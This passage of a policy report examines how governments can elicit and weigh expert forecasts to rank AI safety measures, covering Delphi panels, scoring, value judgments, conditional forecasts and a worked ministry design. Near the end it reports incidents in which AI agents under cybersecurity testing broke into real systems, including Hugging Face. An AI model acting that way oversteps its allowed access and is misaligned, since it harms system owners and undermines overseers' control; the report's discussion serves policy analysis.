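| Prediction markets | 7.07 | 0 | 3 |
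| Face-to-face meetings | 7.21 | – | – |

Delphi's average error was 22% smaller than meetings', but the overall differences between the four methods were not statistically significant. On individual questions, seven of the 30 comparisons with meetings were significant, more than the one or two expected by chance. The methods therefore probably differ on some questions, but the comparisons aren't independent because the same groups answered all ten questions.

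Only Delphi was significantly more accurate than the average of the answers people gave before they interacted, and the improvement was modest. This is the more useful comparison for a ministry choosing between a Delphi study and a plain survey.

The task put methods that share information at a disadvantage because the students had little special knowledge to share. The markets had only four to seven traders each, and the traders couldn't explain why they bought or sold. Meetings had an advantage they would lack in a ministry because no student outranked another. Graefe and Armstrong expected structured methods to do better on real forecasting problems, where people know different things and defer to their superiors, but this experiment couldn't test that.

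Before the experiment, eight experts ranked the methods by expected accuracy, with Delphi first, followed by prediction markets, nominal groups and meetings. Checked against the results, they had ordered five of the six pairs correctly. They misplaced prediction markets, which most of them had experience with. Even the five correct pairs may be partly due to luck, because the differences between methods were so uncertain.

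Other experiments don't settle which method is better. Graefe's thesis, *Prediction Markets versus Alternative Methods*, reports a field experiment in which markets and Delphi did equally well on long-term forecasts. Graefe and Armstrong cite one earlier study in which nominal groups beat Delphi and two that found no difference.

Elections provide the largest comparison of surveys with markets. In one study cited by Graefe and Armstrong, a US election market was closer to the result than 74% of 964 individual polls across five presidential elections. When a later study averaged the polls and scaled down their leads, the market's advantage disappeared. Survey organisers may therefore get some of a market's benefit by processing answers better, though voters reporting their own intentions differ somewhat from experts predicting events.

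The closest thing to a comparison for AI comes from three exercises that happened to ask about solving a Millennium Prize problem before OpenAI's agents solved one. If the chance was the same each year, the 2023 survey's forecast implies about a 7% chance by September 2026. The LEAP experts' median implies a similar 6% for one year, and leading forecasters gave 5% in summer 2026.

All three groups thought the event unlikely, but their estimates don't show which method is better, because the later forecasters had seen more progress and the questions differed. The 2023 survey's question allowed other long-standing problems and ruled out further human input, while LEAP's counted substantial help from AI.

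### Why scores from different exercises don't line up

In *Review of my 2017 Forecasts*, AI policy researcher Brundage (2018) reports a Brier score of 0.22 for his own predictions, close to the 0.21 for the 2016 survey. The two scores aren't comparable, because the exercises covered different questions and a Brier score means little unless the reader knows how hard the questions were.

Much of the problem comes from the formula's last term. If half of all events happen, a forecaster who knows only that rate and gives it as the probability for every event scores 0.25. The same forecaster would score about 0.05 if one event in 20 happened. A panel with no insight into rare disasters can therefore appear far more accurate than a skilled panel answering questions with near-even odds.

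The choice of questions also affects the measured record. An earlier analysis gave the forecasting platform Metaculus a Brier score of 0.237 on AI, barely better than answering 50% every time. *Exploring Metaculus's AI track record* argued that this figure came from a small subset of the questions. It examined 64 yes-or-no questions and 88 about quantities, and found that the platform clearly beat simple baselines.

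The type of question and the time horizon also matter. Brundage did best where he could extend a numerical trend, and worse where he relied on a few optimistic experts. The AI Digest's respondents forecast one year ahead and had recent scores to start from, while the 2016 experts forecast milestones over more than five years without a similar guide. The AI Digest survey's success with test scores is therefore weak evidence that its respondents would beat the 2016 experts over the same period.

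Researchers also often test methods they already favour. Green, Armstrong and Graefe (2007) concluded in *Methods to Elicit Forecasts from Groups* that organisations should use Delphi more widely. Two of them then ran the experiment in which Delphi had the smallest error. They reported that the overall result was not significant and published their data, which makes deliberate bias unlikely. But researchers may be more skilled at running the method they know best. Similarly, Cooke and his colleagues developed the classical model and did much of the work to validate it.

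Finally, a method's record can depend on who took part. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked three groups when AI would complete, with an 80% success rate, software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037. All three groups answered the same question in the same survey, so the nine-year spread comes from the people and not the method. A tournament of superforecasters and a survey of AI researchers could differ by as much just because different people took part.

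## Which parts of a priority are not for safety experts to settle?

A forecast covers only part of what makes something a priority, so even a perfectly calibrated forecaster could not tell a ministry what to fund first. The ministry also needs to know what each measure would achieve and cost, what others are already doing, and who would suffer the harm. It then has to decide how much each outcome matters. Safety practitioners have special knowledge of only some of these parts.

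### The parts of a priority

| Part | What safety practitioners know | Who knows more, or has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the harm | What AI systems can do and how they fail | Police and intelligence services know more about who might misuse them |
| Size of the harm | How far a technical failure could spread | Epidemiologists, bank supervisors and power-grid engineers know more about the damage |
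| Effect of the measure | Whether a safeguard works on current models | Regulators and lawyers know more about whether companies would comply |
| Cost | Staff, computing and delay inside an AI company | Economists know more about costs to everyone else |
| What others already do | Research under way in their own field | Other ministries, funders and foreign governments know their own plans |
| Who bears the harm | Which users a faulty system fails most often | Social scientists and the people affected know more, but whether the pattern is acceptable is a political choice |
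| How much each outcome matters | Nothing that gives their view extra weight | Voters and their representatives decide |

A single estimate can draw on several of these parts. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* considers what would happen if AI enabled another 10% of science and engineering graduates to make viruses as complex as influenza, and helped them plan attacks. It estimates that the annual chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, equivalent to 12,000 extra expected deaths a year, or about $100 billion.

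Those figures imply an average epidemic of 1.4 million deaths (12,000 / 0.0085), which epidemiologists are best placed to check. They also imply a value of about $8 million per life. A government that valued a life at $2 million would get $24 billion from the same epidemiological estimates.

Experts are sometimes reluctant to leave questions outside their field to others. *Opening the research agenda for selection of hot spots for human biomonitoring* describes a Belgian project in which environmental, policy and social experts were each supposed to assess nine candidate sites only within their own field. Natural scientists at the research centre behind the project pushed to assess the public health and research aspects themselves, arguing that they had enough expertise and that it would be simpler. The paper describes this as a move away from independent outside judgment.

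*Health Opportunity Costs* describes a division of labour that suits AI policy better. Clinical experts gave judgments about their disease areas, and policy experts considered those judgments before giving their own. Mills (2023) argues that good policy decisions also need the judgment of non-experts with relevant know-how. A nurse may know, for example, that staff will ignore a warning that appears 50 times a day.

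### When the gravest risk is not the best use of money

Suppose a ministry has an extra £10 million to spend on screening orders for synthetic DNA, inspecting the AI systems that hospitals use for diagnosis, or research into keeping control of advanced AI. The figures in this example are invented and cover the next ten years.

| Measure | Chance of the harm | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths | Share of the risk that £10 million removes | Expected lives saved |
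|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control research | 0.1% | 50 million | 50,000 | 0.1% | 50 |
| DNA screening | 1% | 100,000 | 1,000 | 10% | 100 |
| Hospital inspections | 100% | 800 | 800 | 10% | 80 |

Loss of control is by far the gravest risk, but spending another £10 million on research into it would save the fewest lives because the money would make so little difference. A ranking by severity alone would still put control research first. The MIT and Queensland study, which had no question about tractability, produced a ranking of this kind.

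New facts can change the order. If other countries already paid for most DNA screening, so that the extra money removed only 3% of the risk, screening would save 30 lives and come last. If the chance of losing control were 0.3% instead of 0.1%, control research would save 150 lives and come first. That threefold change is much smaller than the eightfold gap between experts' and superforecasters' estimates of extinction risk in the XPT.

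The order can also change even when the facts stay the same. Suppose losing control would prevent five births for every person it killed, while the population would recover from the other two harms. Suppose also that faulty hospital AI kills only people in the poorest fifth of the population, while the other two harms affect all groups equally.

| How the ministry values lives | Control research | DNA screening | Hospital inspections |
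|---|---|---|---|
| All present lives count equally, and future people don't count | 50 | 100 | 80 |
| A future person counts half as much as a present one | 175 | 100 | 80 |
| A life in the poorest fifth counts double, and future people don't count | 60 | 120 | 160 |

Control research ranks above screening once a future person counts for more than a fifth as much as a present one. Hospital inspections rank above screening once a life in the poorest fifth counts for over a third more than other lives. Experiments on AI cannot determine which weights the ministry should use. Two safety practitioners could agree on every fact and still put control research at opposite ends of the list, and a survey that collected only their rankings would not show why.

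### Morgan's conditions for asking experts

Granger Morgan, a professor of engineering and public policy at Carnegie Mellon University, has spent much of his career asking experts about uncertain quantities, many of them in climate science. His *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making* (2014) argues that experts' probability distributions can be a valuable addition to other evidence for policy if the experts' knowledge gives them a basis for prediction.

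People can know a lot about a subject without being able to predict it. In the slides *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, based partly on that paper, Morgan advises more doubt about experts' predictive skill the further a question moves from natural science and well-tested models towards human behaviour. So a virologist's estimate of how hard a virus is to make deserves more trust than anyone's estimate of whether a terrorist will try to make it.

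Morgan also wants probabilities expressed in numbers instead of words. Members of a committee of the US Environmental Protection Agency's Science Advisory Board assigned probabilities to terms the agency might use about cancer. The lowest probability that counted as "likely" differed between members by a factor of about 10,000. Two survey respondents who both call an AI catastrophe "likely" could disagree just as much about its probability.

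Even numerical estimates need careful questioning, because people tend to stay too close to the first figure they think of. Morgan therefore asks for the extremes first and the best estimate last, and challenges the answers. In his example, a colleague says that driving to the airport takes at most 45 minutes. When Morgan asks whether it has ever taken longer, the colleague remembers a 60-minute drive that made him miss a flight, and raises his maximum to 65 minutes. An 11-minute online questionnaire has no interviewer to challenge answers in this way.

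Morgan chooses experts to cover all the major views in a field, not to represent its members in proportion, and he generally prefers to show their answers separately. He especially warns against combining them before a non-linear calculation. Suppose one expert thinks each person with a new disease will infect 0.5 others, and another thinks 2.5. In the fifth round of infection, one original case leads to 0.03 new cases on the first estimate (0.5⁵) and 98 on the second (2.5⁵). Using their average, 1.5, gives about eight new cases, which neither expert expects.

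In tournaments, the median forecast was more accurate than most individual ones, which seems to conflict with this advice. But a median is most useful for a single question with a clear answer. A minister preparing for an epidemic needs to know that one expert expects it to die out and another expects it to spread rapidly, because the two cases call for different plans.

### Can experts keep their values out of their advice?

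According to Dressel (2022), the value-free ideal has lost much of its support among specialists. This ideal holds that social and ethical values may influence what scientists study, but not what they conclude from the evidence. It is a version of the simple proposal that experts report facts and leave values to ministers.

*Values in Science*, by the philosopher Heather Douglas, traces one of the main objections to value-free science back to Richard Rudner. He argued in 1953 that evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so scientists must decide how much evidence is enough, and that this depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. Philosophers call the chance of such a mistake inductive risk.

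The argument can be put as a formula. If missing a real danger is M times as bad as a false alarm, an adviser should call something dangerous when its probability exceeds

1 / (1 + M)

Suppose two testers both estimate a 20% chance that a model could help a novice make a pathogen. One thinks that missing the danger would be nine times as bad as a false alarm, so her threshold is 10% and she calls the model dangerous. The other thinks the two mistakes are equally bad, so his threshold is 50% and he doesn't. They agree about the evidence but give the ministry opposite advice.

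Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists should just report the probability. The ministry would then hear "20%" from both testers and could set its own threshold. Rudner had anticipated this reply and argued that scientists must still decide whether they have enough evidence for the 20%. Isaac Levi argued that scientists should follow shared rules of inference whatever the social consequences.

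Douglas argues that scientists make these judgments earlier, when they classify their data. In one case, toxicologists examined liver slides from rats dosed with dioxin, a pollutant, and disagreed about which showed cancerous changes. Repeating the study with a better method would have cost millions of dollars. AI testers face a similar problem when a model gives a partly useful answer to a question about weapons, because the success rate they report depends on whether they count that answer as a success.

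Douglas instead proposes limiting the role that values play when scientists assess evidence. Values may help them decide whether the evidence is sufficient, which she calls an indirect role, but may not serve as evidence themselves, which would be a direct role. A tester may therefore accept weaker evidence of danger because a missed danger would be disastrous, but may not treat a wish for stricter laws as a reason to conclude that a model is dangerous.

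Douglas's critics disagree about what is wrong with her view. Kevin Elliott finds it unclear whether her distinction is about the logic of an argument or about whether the consequences are intended. Daniel Steel and Kyle Powys Whyte doubt that anyone can tell which role a value played in another person's reasoning, and would instead allow values that don't obstruct the search for truth. Matthew Brown questions giving evidence automatic priority over values, since evidence can be faulty and value judgments can come from careful inquiry. By contrast, "The Myth of Objective Scientists", a review in *Issues in Science and Technology*, criticizes Douglas for still accepting that science can be value-free in some circumstances.

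Douglas argues that when a scientist's reasoning is hidden, people can still look at how the scientist responds to new evidence. Someone who never changes position as uncertainty shrinks either weighs the possible mistakes in an extreme way or is using values as evidence, and either way others have reason not to rely on that person. This test works only if the new evidence bears closely on the claim. A small trial of laboratory skills, for instance, gives forecasters only a modest reason to change their estimates of outbreak risk.

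Jeffrey's advice still solves much of the problem for a ministry, because a stated probability lets ministers choose the threshold. Testers can show some of the remaining judgments by reporting results under both strict and lenient scoring. If a model crosses a danger threshold only under lenient scoring, the ministry knows that the result depends on the choice of scoring.

### Interests and disclosure

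Respondents may work in the field they are ranking, or for a company that a proposed measure would bind. These interests don't always lead to the expected answers. In the 2023 survey, company staff supported the practices more than other respondents did.

Disclosing respondents' fields of work lets readers check whether a result depends on people with a stake in it. Suppose 20 of 50 respondents work on testing for dangerous capabilities and rate the importance of that field 4.6 out of 5, while the other 30 rate it 3.8. Everyone rates security research 4.0. Testing ranks first with an average of 4.12, but without the 20 specialists its average drops to 3.8, below security research.

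But disclosure doesn't show why the specialists gave higher ratings. They may want more funding, know something the others don't, or have chosen the field because they already thought it important. Removing them would correct a bias in the first case but lose knowledge in the second. In a small field, removing everyone with a stake might leave nobody who understands the measure.

Some interests are also hard to declare. A researcher who has publicly argued for a policy for ten years may lose face by changing her mind, even if she has no money at stake. Detailed disclosure can weaken a survey's anonymity, since an employer and a speciality may be enough to identify someone. Broad categories, such as "works for a company the measure would bind", protect respondents better but give readers less to check.

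In an interview with SAPEA, which brings together European academies to provide science advice, Douglas argued for abandoning one common remedy, the idea of the independent adviser who speaks truth to power. But a ministry can accept that no adviser is free of values and still refuse to let a company's employees decide which rules apply to that company.

### Why a ministry might defer to practitioners anyway

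Practitioners may be the only people who know which measures are feasible. *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, warns that whether a safeguard is appropriate and effective may depend on the model and how its developer releases it. For example, a company can cut off a user who reaches its model through an online service, but not one who has downloaded the model. Officials who didn't know this might write a rule that some developers couldn't follow.

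This is a strong reason to ask practitioners what is possible, but not a reason to let them decide what is worth doing. Developers also have an interest in calling expensive safeguards impractical. A ministry can test that claim by checking whether a competitor already uses the safeguard, or by asking former employees who no longer have a financial stake.

Waiting for better evidence is also a decision. *A comparison of two methods for expert elicitation in health technology assessments* points out that delay can cause losses, the law may not allow it, and the missing evidence may never arrive. *The use of expert elicitation in environmental health impact assessment* calls formal elicitation one of the only options when policy can't wait for conclusive science. IFP's *Can policymakers trust forecasters* (2023) quotes Morgan and Max Henrion, who wrote in 1990 that expert judgments may be seriously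 flawed but are often "the only game in town".

In an invented example, a safeguard costs £10 million a year and has a 50% chance of working, in which case it saves 40 lives a year. A two-year trial would show whether it works. Using the safeguard during those two years instead of waiting would cost £20 million and save 40 lives on average, or £500,000 per life. A government willing to spend £2 million to save a life should start at once and run the trial at the same time. Waiting would look better if the safeguard were hard to withdraw, or if introducing it everywhere left the trial without a comparison group.

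Practitioners may be the best available source for the 50% and perhaps for the 40 lives, but the £2 million is for the government to decide. Morgan adds that elicitation should not become a cheap substitute for research, and a government that acts early on expert judgment still has good reason to pay for the trial.

### What conditional forecasts add, and what they miss

Unlike ordinary rankings, conditional forecasts connect a measure to an outcome. For example, a ministry could compare the cost of model safeguards and DNA screening with the fall in epidemic risk that experts forecast in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study.

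A condition can change a forecast without causing the event being forecast. Parry and colleagues report that forecasters would double their estimate of the chance of a human-caused outbreak if a repeat of the laboratory trial showed a fivefold benefit from language models. Running the trial wouldn't cause outbreaks, but the result would be evidence of how dangerous the models had become.

The adoption of a policy can be evidence about other facts in the same way. In *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* (2025), Dynomight distinguishes P(A|B), the probability of A if B is observed, from P(A|do(B)), the probability of A if somebody brings B about. People with high vitamin D levels are about 56% as likely to die in a given year as people with low levels. But they are also richer, thinner and less likely to smoke, and randomised trials suggest that taking vitamin D reduces the risk of death only a little,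 if at all.

Suppose there is a 25% chance that the next AI models are dangerous. Dangerous models have a 40% chance of causing a serious accident, and safe ones have a 4% chance. Licensing would halve both risks. Officials have inside information, so there is an 80% chance they will introduce licensing if the models are dangerous and a 10% chance if they are safe.

| | With licensing | Without licensing |
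|---|---|---|
| Accurate conditional forecast of an accident | 15% | 6% |
| Chance of an accident if a coin toss decided on licensing | 6.5% | 13% |

The conditional forecasts are correct, but they make licensing look harmful because officials usually introduce it when the models are dangerous. A minister who mistook the forecasts for estimates of licensing's effect would reject a policy that halves the risk.

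The economist Robin Hanson, who proposed futarchy, or using conditional prediction markets to choose government policies, thinks the problem is manageable. *Decision Selection Bias* argues that conditional and causal estimates differ only when the decision maker uses information that market prices lack. In the licensing example, forecasters who knew that the models were dangerous would see licensing's true effect, giving a 20% chance of an accident with it and 40% without. *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* therefore recommends letting people with inside information trade and announcing decisions just before they happen.

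Another of his remedies is to leave some decisions to chance. A government could, for instance, randomly reject 5% of the proposals it would otherwise accept. If forecasters considered only cases in which officials wanted licensing, they would put the chance of an accident at 15% with licensing and 30% if the draw blocked it, correctly finding that licensing halves the risk. A parliament is unlikely to leave a major safety law to a lottery, but a regulator could randomly choose which companies to inspect first.

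Dynomight argues that letting a market choose the policy doesn't solve the problem, because even the market's ranking of the options can be wrong. Suppose traders buy contracts on two coins. The organisers will toss the coin whose contract has the higher price, pay holders of that contract $1 if the coin lands heads, and refund all bets on the other coin. The first coin has a 60% chance of heads. The second has a 59% chance of being a coin that always lands heads, and otherwise always lands tails. A trader may still pay more for the second coin's contract, because if others discover that the coin always lands tails, the price will fall and the trader will get a refund. One reader objected that this reasoning fails for bids large enough to decide which coin is tossed, and the two did not settle the matter.

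Surveys don't involve trading, so organisers can ask about the effect of licensing more directly. They could tell respondents to suppose that a government introduced licensing by drawing lots, so that respondents would have no reason to treat the law as a sign that the models were dangerous. But their answers would depend on their own understanding of cause and effect, and nobody could score them unless a government really did draw lots.

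## How would one design a ranking that a ministry could use?

Suppose a ministry has £60 million for AI safety and is considering six measures that cost £20 million each, so it can fund three. It asks a panel of outside experts to rank them. The measures are screening of synthetic DNA orders, outside audits of AI models, research on monitoring AI agents, cyber defences for hospitals, a public register of the AI systems that government uses, and labels for AI-generated images. The ministry, the panel and their figures are invented and are not evidence about the merits of real measures.

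Official guidance already covers much of this work. *Guidance on Expert Knowledge Elicitation in Food and Feed Safety Risk Assessment* (2014) explains how the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which assesses food risks for the EU, collects experts' estimates when data are missing. The guidance is still in use. Lund University's *Commissioned training in Expert Knowledge Elicitation* (2025) describes a four-year training programme for EFSA that refers to it.

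### Weeks 1 to 3: write the decision down

The ministry first writes the question the ranking should answer, such as "Which three of these six measures would prevent the most harm in this country over the next five years?" Ministers also make the value judgments, such as how much money a life is worth and whether harm to poorer people counts for more. The European Food Safety Authority recommends that a separate group choose and question the experts, so that the people who defined the problem can judge the result independently.

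Staff then split the decision into quantities that somebody can estimate:

harm prevented = chance of the harm × loss if it happens × share that the measure prevents

The panel doesn't have time to estimate everything carefully. Under EFSA's approach, staff roughly estimate each quantity and give it a range that is at least twice as likely to contain the true value as not. They then move one quantity at a time to each end of its range and see how much the result changes.

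| Quantity, for outside audits | Rough estimate | Harm prevented at each end | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a serious AI-agent incident | 40% ± 20 points | £40m, £120m | £80m |
| Loss if it happens | £1bn ± £250m | £60m, £100m | £40m |
| Share that audits prevent | 20% ± 15 points | £20m, £140m | £120m |

The panel should therefore estimate the share and the chance, and the ministry's economists can estimate the loss. Food Standards Australia New Zealand (2024) describes a similar division of labour. Experts estimate how much of the illness from each of ten pathogens comes from each type of food, and officials combine those shares with separate estimates of what the illnesses cost.

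This step is harder for AI than for food. Food scientists can usually agree on a simple model of how bacteria multiply between the border and the plate. For AI, an expert might think that audits work mainly by making companies more careful before the auditor arrives, and staff could easily leave that effect out of the formula. Before settling on a formula, staff should ask a few experts whether it omits an important way that a measure works.

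### Weeks 4 to 7: write questions that experts can answer

EFSA wants questions about quantities that someone could in principle observe, in units the experts use at work. In its example, the model needs a growth rate for bacteria, but food inspectors think in levels of contamination. The question therefore describes a shipment with 100 units of bacteria per gram at the border and asks what the level will be when the shipment reaches the end user. Staff divide the answer by 100 to get the rate.

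The ministry can do the same by asking, "Of the next 20 serious incidents involving AI agents, how many would these audits prevent?" and dividing by 20. A laboratory can measure bacteria, but nobody can observe the incidents that would have happened without audits. The answers would be easier to check if the ministry instead asked how many of the 20 will involve a fault that the audit rules require auditors to test for. Reviewers could count those incidents later, though auditors might still miss some of the faults.

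The panel estimates 11 main quantities: the effects of six measures and the chances of five harms. There are only five harms because audits and monitoring research address the same one. Staff add ten seed questions and three forecasts of figures that will be known within a year, such as the number of AI-agent incidents that companies report to the regulator. At five minutes each, the 24 questions take two hours, which is when fatigue sets in, according to EFSA. With 50 measures, estimating the effects alone would take more than four hours, so the ministry has to shorten its list before it consults the panel.

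Seed questions are the hardest to write. EFSA recommends at least ten for each discipline, so a panel of AI researchers, cybersecurity specialists, biologists and regulators would need at least 40, even though each person answers only ten. If staff can't write enough good ones, they should weight the experts equally and use the seed questions only to check for overconfidence.

EFSA also asks candidates how often, and how soon, they find out whether their professional judgments were accurate. If most of them work on problems that are hard to predict or learn from, EFSA suggests reconsidering the exercise. Many AI specialists would have to answer "never" for questions about catastrophes. EFSA acknowledges that experts on a new technology must rely on rough analogies with older ones. The ministry may still have to decide this year, so it should go ahead but expect wide ranges.

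Four people who did not write the questionnaire then test it, in line with EFSA's advice to use three to five. Staff also prepare two wordings for a split ballot. Half the panel will estimate how many of the 20 incidents a measure would prevent, and the other half how many would still happen. If the experts' averages across the six measures typically vary by ten percentage points, two groups of 12 can reveal a wording effect only if it averages about eight points or more.

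### Weeks 4 to 8: invite people who disagree

While some staff write questions, others invite 48 people, 12 from each of four camps. EFSA advises listing the kinds of expertise needed before looking for names. It also suggests asking candidates to nominate "counter-experts" who hold opposing views, so that nominations don't skew the list toward one view. Inviting people by phone may work better than by letter, and a letter may work better than an email.

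| Camp | Invited | Took part |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety practitioners | 12 | 10 |
| Academic machine-learning researchers, including sceptics | 12 | 4 |
| Security and public health specialists | 12 | 6 |
| Regulators, hospital managers and others who would run the measures | 12 | 4 |

EFSA sets a minimum of five experts and quotes a researcher who found, across more than 20 panels, that adding experts beyond 8 to 15 changed the findings little. The ministry needs more because it wants to compare camps, and four people are very few to represent a camp.

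The ministry should publish this table and the reasons people gave for declining. EFSA's reports must also mention experts who declined and discuss how their absence affects the use of the results. If most of the eight missing academics called the questions too speculative, the four who took part are probably more worried about AI than their colleagues. Staff can group the reasons by camp and name people only with their permission.

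EFSA warns that elicitation can't resolve hidden conflicts, and advises changing the panel if its members are likely to answer strategically. That is difficult in AI safety, where so many specialists have a stake, so the ministry can instead ask panelists to declare their interests, then check whether the results depend on the answers of those who have a stake.

### Weeks 9 to 14: collect answers, discuss, collect again

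Experts spend about 90 minutes learning to express uncertainty as a range. They then answer all 24 questions alone, before the ministry sends them anything beyond the basic facts. For each quantity, they give a low, a middle and a high value, with a short reason and their main source. The sources will show whether the estimates need to be corrected for shared information.

Three mixed groups of eight then discuss the answers for two hours. EFSA considers six to ten people best for a workshop. It also warns that groups tend to discuss what everyone already knows, so the moderator should ask each person about their own speciality. If nobody in the room supports an important view, the moderator should ask the group to consider it anyway and record that it had no supporter present.

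The groups can meet online. *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming, Walshe and colleagues, 2018) describes a remote exercise in which pooled estimates were almost always better than individual ones. The feedback stage helped clear up ambiguous wording and improved the estimates further.

Afterwards, each expert privately answers the 11 main questions again, and the ministry publishes both sets of answers. The process takes each expert about six and a half hours, for which EFSA would recommend a modest fee. The commission lasts 16 weeks, including two weeks for analysis. EFSA allows five to ten weeks for each Delphi round, so 16 weeks is realistic for two rounds but leaves little room for delay.

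### Weeks 15 and 16: reweight the camps and report tiers

The table shows the average estimate of harm prevented, in millions of pounds, after the second round.

| Measure | Safety practitioners (10) | Academics (4) | Security and health (6) | Regulators and managers (4) | All people equal | All camps equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNA screening | 90 | 80 | 100 | 80 | 89 | 88 |
| Outside audits | 85 | 85 | 90 | 90 | 87 | 88 |
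| Monitoring research | 110 | 25 | 60 | 35 | 71 | 58 |
| Hospital defences | 40 | 70 | 75 | 85 | 61 | 68 |
| Public register | 50 | 30 | 35 | 25 | 39 | 35 |
| Image labels | 15 | 25 | 20 | 20 | 19 | 20 |

DNA screening and audits take the top two places under both weightings. Third place, which comes with £20 million, goes to monitoring research if every person counts equally, because practitioners make up 42% of the panel, and to hospital defences if every camp counts equally.

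Neither weighting is neutral. Weighting the camps equally gives each academic two and a half times the influence of each practitioner, although practitioners may know more about monitoring agents. The ministry should therefore publish the practitioners' share of the weight at which the ranking changes, so that ministers can debate whether that share is too large. If the other three camps split the remaining weight equally, monitoring research comes third whenever practitioners have more than about 34% of the total.

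Suppose that, within a camp, experts' views of the gap between two measures typically vary by £25 million. The gap between two panel averages then has a standard error of about £5 million. Second place is at least three standard errors ahead of third under either weighting, but the gap between monitoring research and hospital defences is slightly under two. Errors that the experts share would add to this uncertainty. The ministry can report three tiers:

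| Tier | Measure | Likely places | Panel's 90% range for harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fund | DNA screening | 1–2 | £5m–£310m |
| Fund | Outside audits | 1–2 | £10m–£260m |
| Fund one | Monitoring research | 3–4 | £0–£350m |
| Fund one | Hospital defences | 3–4 | £20m–£140m |
| Don't fund | Public register | 5 | £5m–£90m |
| Don't fund | Image labels | 6 | £0–£50m |

The last two columns describe different kinds of uncertainty. Each measure's range of places is narrow because the panel clearly prefers some measures to others, but the ranges of benefit are wide because the experts don't know how much harm any measure would prevent. A minister who wants a dependable benefit has reason to choose hospital defences, while one willing to risk getting nothing for a chance at a larger gain might choose monitoring research. A list of ranks could not have shown that image labels would barely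 repay their £20 million cost, and so would add little even if the ministry had money left over.

The report should also print the strongest dissent in the dissenter's own words. Suppose a hospital manager writes that public money for monitoring research would add nothing, because AI companies already spend far more on it. The ministry could then check that claim before it decides. EFSA advises telling experts at the start that they can't veto the result, but it wants the report to mention any complaints that affect how people should use the result.

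### What to do if the top tier changes

If a measure is in the top tier under some reasonable weightings but not others, the ministry should fund it one year at a time and find out what the camps disagree about. It can commit to longer funding for measures that are in the top tier under every reasonable weighting.

A later ranking may also demote a measure that the ministry is funding. Staff should first check whether the same people changed their minds, because a new panel can produce a new order without any new evidence. Even a real change may not justify stopping. Suppose the ministry has spent £12 million of the £20 million for audits when the estimate of the harm they would prevent falls from £87 million to £50 million. The audits prevent harm only if they are finished. Spending the remaining £8 million would therefore prevent £6.25 of harm per pound, compared with £3.50 per pound for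 a new £20 million measure that prevents £70 million of harm, so the ministry should finish the audits first.

### How quickly does a ranking go out of date?

Saeri and colleagues published their Delphi panel's answers in June 2026 but collected them in late 2025, so the panel's ratings of dangerous capabilities, cyberattacks and AI that pursues its own goals can't reflect the incidents reported since. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as METR describes in its August 2026 investigation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which its models broke into real systems during tests.

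Nobody knows how much the break-ins would have changed those ratings, but people who had expected them would have less reason to change theirs. Suppose one expert gives a 20% chance that companies' control over their agents is seriously inadequate, another gives 80%, and both think such break-ins are three times as likely if control is inadequate. After the break-ins, the first should move to 43% and the second to 92%. The first expert moves almost twice as far, which narrows the gap between them.

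A shift of this kind could settle which option the ministry ranks third. If every expert raised the chance of a serious AI-agent incident by a fifth, monitoring research would rise from £58 million to £69 million with all camps weighted equally. It would then rank above hospital defences under both weightings.

Saeri and colleagues suggest tracking experts' judgments over time as AI develops. The ministry should fix its dates and triggers before it sees the first results, so that nobody can later time a repeat to get a preferred answer. Reasonable ones would be:

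| Date or event | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| Six months after the second round | The 11 main questions, with the same experts (about an hour each) |
| Eighteen months after the second round | The full exercise, with new invitations |
| A serious incident of a kind to which the panel gave less than a 10% chance that year | Questions about that harm and the measures against it |
| Two of the three short-term forecasts miss most experts' ranges | All 11 main questions |
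| A new AI model passes a dangerous-capability test at least a year earlier than the panel expected | Questions about the harms that the capability could cause |
| Another funder takes on a measure, or its cost changes by a quarter | The effect and cost of that measure |

After a dramatic incident, the ministry should wait a few weeks before surveying experts, so that investigators can establish the facts. Experts who answer the next day may react to headlines that turn out to be wrong. The break-ins of summer 2026 would probably have met the third condition for a panel of sceptics but not for one that already expected them.

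### One page of questions for an existing ranking

Many officials will not have 16 weeks or a budget for experts, but they can still ask the organisers of an existing ranking these questions.

| Question | What to do if the answer is unsatisfactory |
|---|---|
| Did respondents rank dangers, measures or uses of extra money? | Don't use a ranking of dangers to choose between measures |
| What exact wording did they see, and did it mention costs? | If it didn't, treat support as agreement in principle |
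| Who wrote the list of options, and what did respondents say was missing? | Add the missing options before deciding |
| How many people did the organisers invite, how many finished, and who declined? | Write "respondents", not "experts", when quoting percentages |
| How many people rated each item? | Ignore the exact place of any item with fewer than about ten ratings |
| How large are the gaps compared with their margins of error? | Group items that are close together |
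| Does the order change if each camp counts equally? | Present the affected items as a choice for ministers |
| Did people answer before they saw a reading list or one another's views? | Ask for the earlier answers, or for respondents' sources |
| Has anyone scored these people on similar questions? | Don't treat their percentages as measured risks |
| When did they answer, and what has happened since? | Ask a few of them whether they would change their answers |
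| Who paid, and who designed and analysed the survey? | Look for a similar result from organisers with different interests |
| What is the best objection that a respondent made? | Ask someone from the least represented camp for one |

An official could answer most of these for the MIT and Queensland study in an afternoon, because the team published its data and a long list of limitations. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded the study and reviewed its design, but Saeri and colleagues state that the bank did not influence the data or the analysis. Many of the experts on the panel are also co-authors of the paper, so their endorsement of its conclusions isn't an outside review. The first question matters most to a funder, because the panel rated dangers rather than measures to address them.

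If organisers can't release individual answers for privacy reasons, the official can ask them to reweight the camps and send only the new ranking. This should take an analyst about an hour once the data is in a spreadsheet.
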